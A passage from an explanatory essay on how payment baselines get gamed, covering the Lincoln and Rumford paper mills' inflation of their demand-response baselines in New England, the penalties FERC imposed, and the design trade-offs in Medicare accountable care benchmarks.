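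The rest came from the short initial period. Each of the five days determined a fifth of the baseline, and the freeze then applied that baseline to about 125 paid days. One extra megawatt-hour on a baseline day could therefore earn payment for up to 25 megawatt-hours that the mill never saved. The table compares this with the Medicare benchmark, before the organisation's half share:

| Baseline | Later units that one extra unit adds to the baseline |
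| --- | --- |
| Medicare, three-year contract, last year at 60% | 1.8 |
| Medicare, three-year contract, equal weights | 1 |
| Five initial days, then frozen for 125 days | 25 |
| Five initial days, then updated daily with a gain of 7% | 2.8 |
| Sixty initial days, then frozen for 125 days | 2.1 |
| Sixty initial days, then updated daily with a gain of 7% | 0.2 |

A longer initial period would have helped about as much as daily updating. To inflate a 60-day baseline by the same amount, Rumford would have had to spend about $1.4 million on extra power, half of what it later received. As with the network monitor, a longer record forces a manipulator to plant more data. The New England baseline had a very short memory when a participant joined and a very long one afterwards, and each made the other easier to exploit.

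However, daily updating hurts honest participants. A mill that really did cut its use by 3 megawatts every day would also lose half of its measured reduction in two weeks, and eventually the grid would stop paying for it. The formula treats a lasting reduction the same as the end of a temporary increase. Skipping the days with accepted offers works much better when those days are rare, because the ordinary days in between keep the baseline up to date.

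To make such days rarer, ISO New England raised the minimum offer from $50 to $121 per megawatt-hour in February 2008, so that it would accept fewer offers and update baselines more often. Lincoln's last accepted offer was on 7 February, just before the increase. ISO New England had told FERC that changing the baseline formula itself could take from several months to more than a year.

### What the mills argued and what they paid

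Lincoln argued that it had set its baseline honestly. It said the old generator was unreliable, so the mill's use without it was a fair estimate of normal use. It also said no rule prohibited what it had done, nobody had warned it, and its generator was already a form of demand response that deserved payment.

FERC rejected these arguments. Lincoln had turned the generator down only during the hours and days that set the baseline, when running it would have been cheaper than buying power. FERC decided that this had no legitimate purpose and that a weakness in the programme didn't excuse exploiting it. In August 2013 it imposed a $5 million penalty and ordered Lincoln to give up the $379,016.

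Rumford admitted the facts in its settlement but neither admitted nor denied fraud. Its senior managers had repeatedly asked whether the plan was legitimate, and the consultant had assured them that it was. The company agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return the $2.84 million, but it was bankrupt, and the regulator accepted $3.04 million in all, of which only $200,000 was a penalty. In two further orders, FERC (2013) held the consulting firm and its managing member separately liable.

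The regulator could ask why the mill's consumption had changed, so it was harder to fool than the baseline formula, which predicted consumption by a fixed rule. But the regulator's investigation took years and recovered the money only after consumers had paid. Rumford's bankruptcy also shows that a large penalty may deter little if the company can't pay it.

### Using other participants' data

When basing a forecast on a participant's own past creates problems, a payer can base it partly on other participants' past instead. Douven and colleagues suggested benchmarks that use other organisations' spending, and they cite Medicaid payments to psychiatric hospitals in New Hampshire as a case where comparison with peers had worked well. A provider then doesn't lower its own target by saving money or raise it by overspending.

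But participants differ for reasons other than effort. Suppose an organisation spends $9,500 per patient in a region that averages $10,500. If CMS closes half of the gap, the benchmark is $10,000, and the organisation earns a bonus of $250 per patient without changing anything. A second organisation in the same region spends $11,500. If CMS closes a quarter of its gap, its benchmark is $11,250, so it has to cut $250 per patient before it is credited with any savings.

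Organisations like the second may leave. Cappello's estimates imply that the odds of leaving more than tripled when CMS applied an adjustment that lowered the benchmark, but hardly changed when the adjustment raised it. For this reason, Rose, Zaslavsky and McWilliams (*Variation in Accountable Care Organization Spending and Sensitivity to Risk Adjustment*, 2016) had recommended moving gradually towards regional averages, and the rules do phase in the adjustment. But losing the high spenders matters, because they may have the most room to cut spending.

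Cappello proposes raising an efficient organisation's benchmark only if the organisation also saves money relative to its own past, and not lowering a high-spending organisation's benchmark if it saves. This would keep some of the protection against the ratchet effect while paying less to organisations that change nothing.

Benchmarks based on an organisation's own past spending can also reward organisations that change nothing. *Convergence in health care spending across counties in New York* finds that counties with high spending tended to move back towards the average, so providers there could beat a forecast based on their own past without doing anything differently. A provider that happens to join after an unusually expensive year would benefit in the same way, especially if that year has a 60% weight in its benchmark.

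A regional average also protects less against a participant that makes up much of the region. If an organisation treats 40% of the region's patients, spending an extra dollar per patient in every base year raises the regional average by 40 cents. A benchmark based half on its own past and half on the region then rises by 70 cents, compared with about 50 cents for an organisation with a negligible share of the patients. The rules for contracts from July 2019 to 2023 partly address this by giving national growth a weight equal to the organisation's share of the region's patients when updating the benchmark for growth, so a dominant organisation has less influence over its own update.

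For electricity, the best baseline depends on the customer. A utility with thousands of similar homes could pay a random half of them to cut back on a given day and use the other half as the baseline. No household could then raise its baseline by using more electricity beforehand. A paper mill with its own generator has few close counterparts, so it is hard to avoid basing its baseline on its own past use.

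### Targets that ignore recent performance

Another approach is to set a participant's initial baseline from its own history but fix the baseline's later growth in advance. *Accountable Care Organization Efficiency on Entry and Shared Savings Bonuses* recommends this for Medicare, with slower growth for inefficient organisations and faster growth for efficient ones. Benchmarks would then converge without penalising organisations for saving money.

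CMS has partly adopted the idea by including a growth forecast in its benchmark updates. NAACOS's *Flawed Benchmark Policy Taxes Accountable Care's Most Successful Providers* explains that the agency wanted to let benchmarks grow faster than actual spending when organisations slowed that spending. NAACOS, which represents these organisations, says that inaccurate forecasts have instead lowered their benchmarks.

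*Under pressure*, by the actuarial consultancy Milliman, supports the complaint with numbers. Milliman projected that the forecast would reduce benchmark growth by 2.9% for organisations that started in 2024 and by 1.1% for those that started in 2025. The first figure implies that the forecast was almost nine percentage points too low, because its weight is one third. Savings averaged 4.2% of the benchmark in 2023, so a 2.9% reduction could cancel most of an organisation's measured savings. Fixing the forecast in advance prevents participants from manipulating it, but also prevents it from reflecting real changes in costs.

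CMS's LEAD model, a separate programme for accountable care organisations, doesn't update the base years. According to the consultancy Wakely, an organisation that starts in 2027 will keep 2024 to 2026 as its base years. This removes the ratchet effect, since savings made after entry can't lower the baseline, but it also makes spending before entry more valuable. If the three base years are weighted equally, an extra dollar spent in one of them would add a total of $3.33 to the benchmarks over a ten-year contract, compared with $1 over a three-year contract. CMS published these terms before the last base year had ended.
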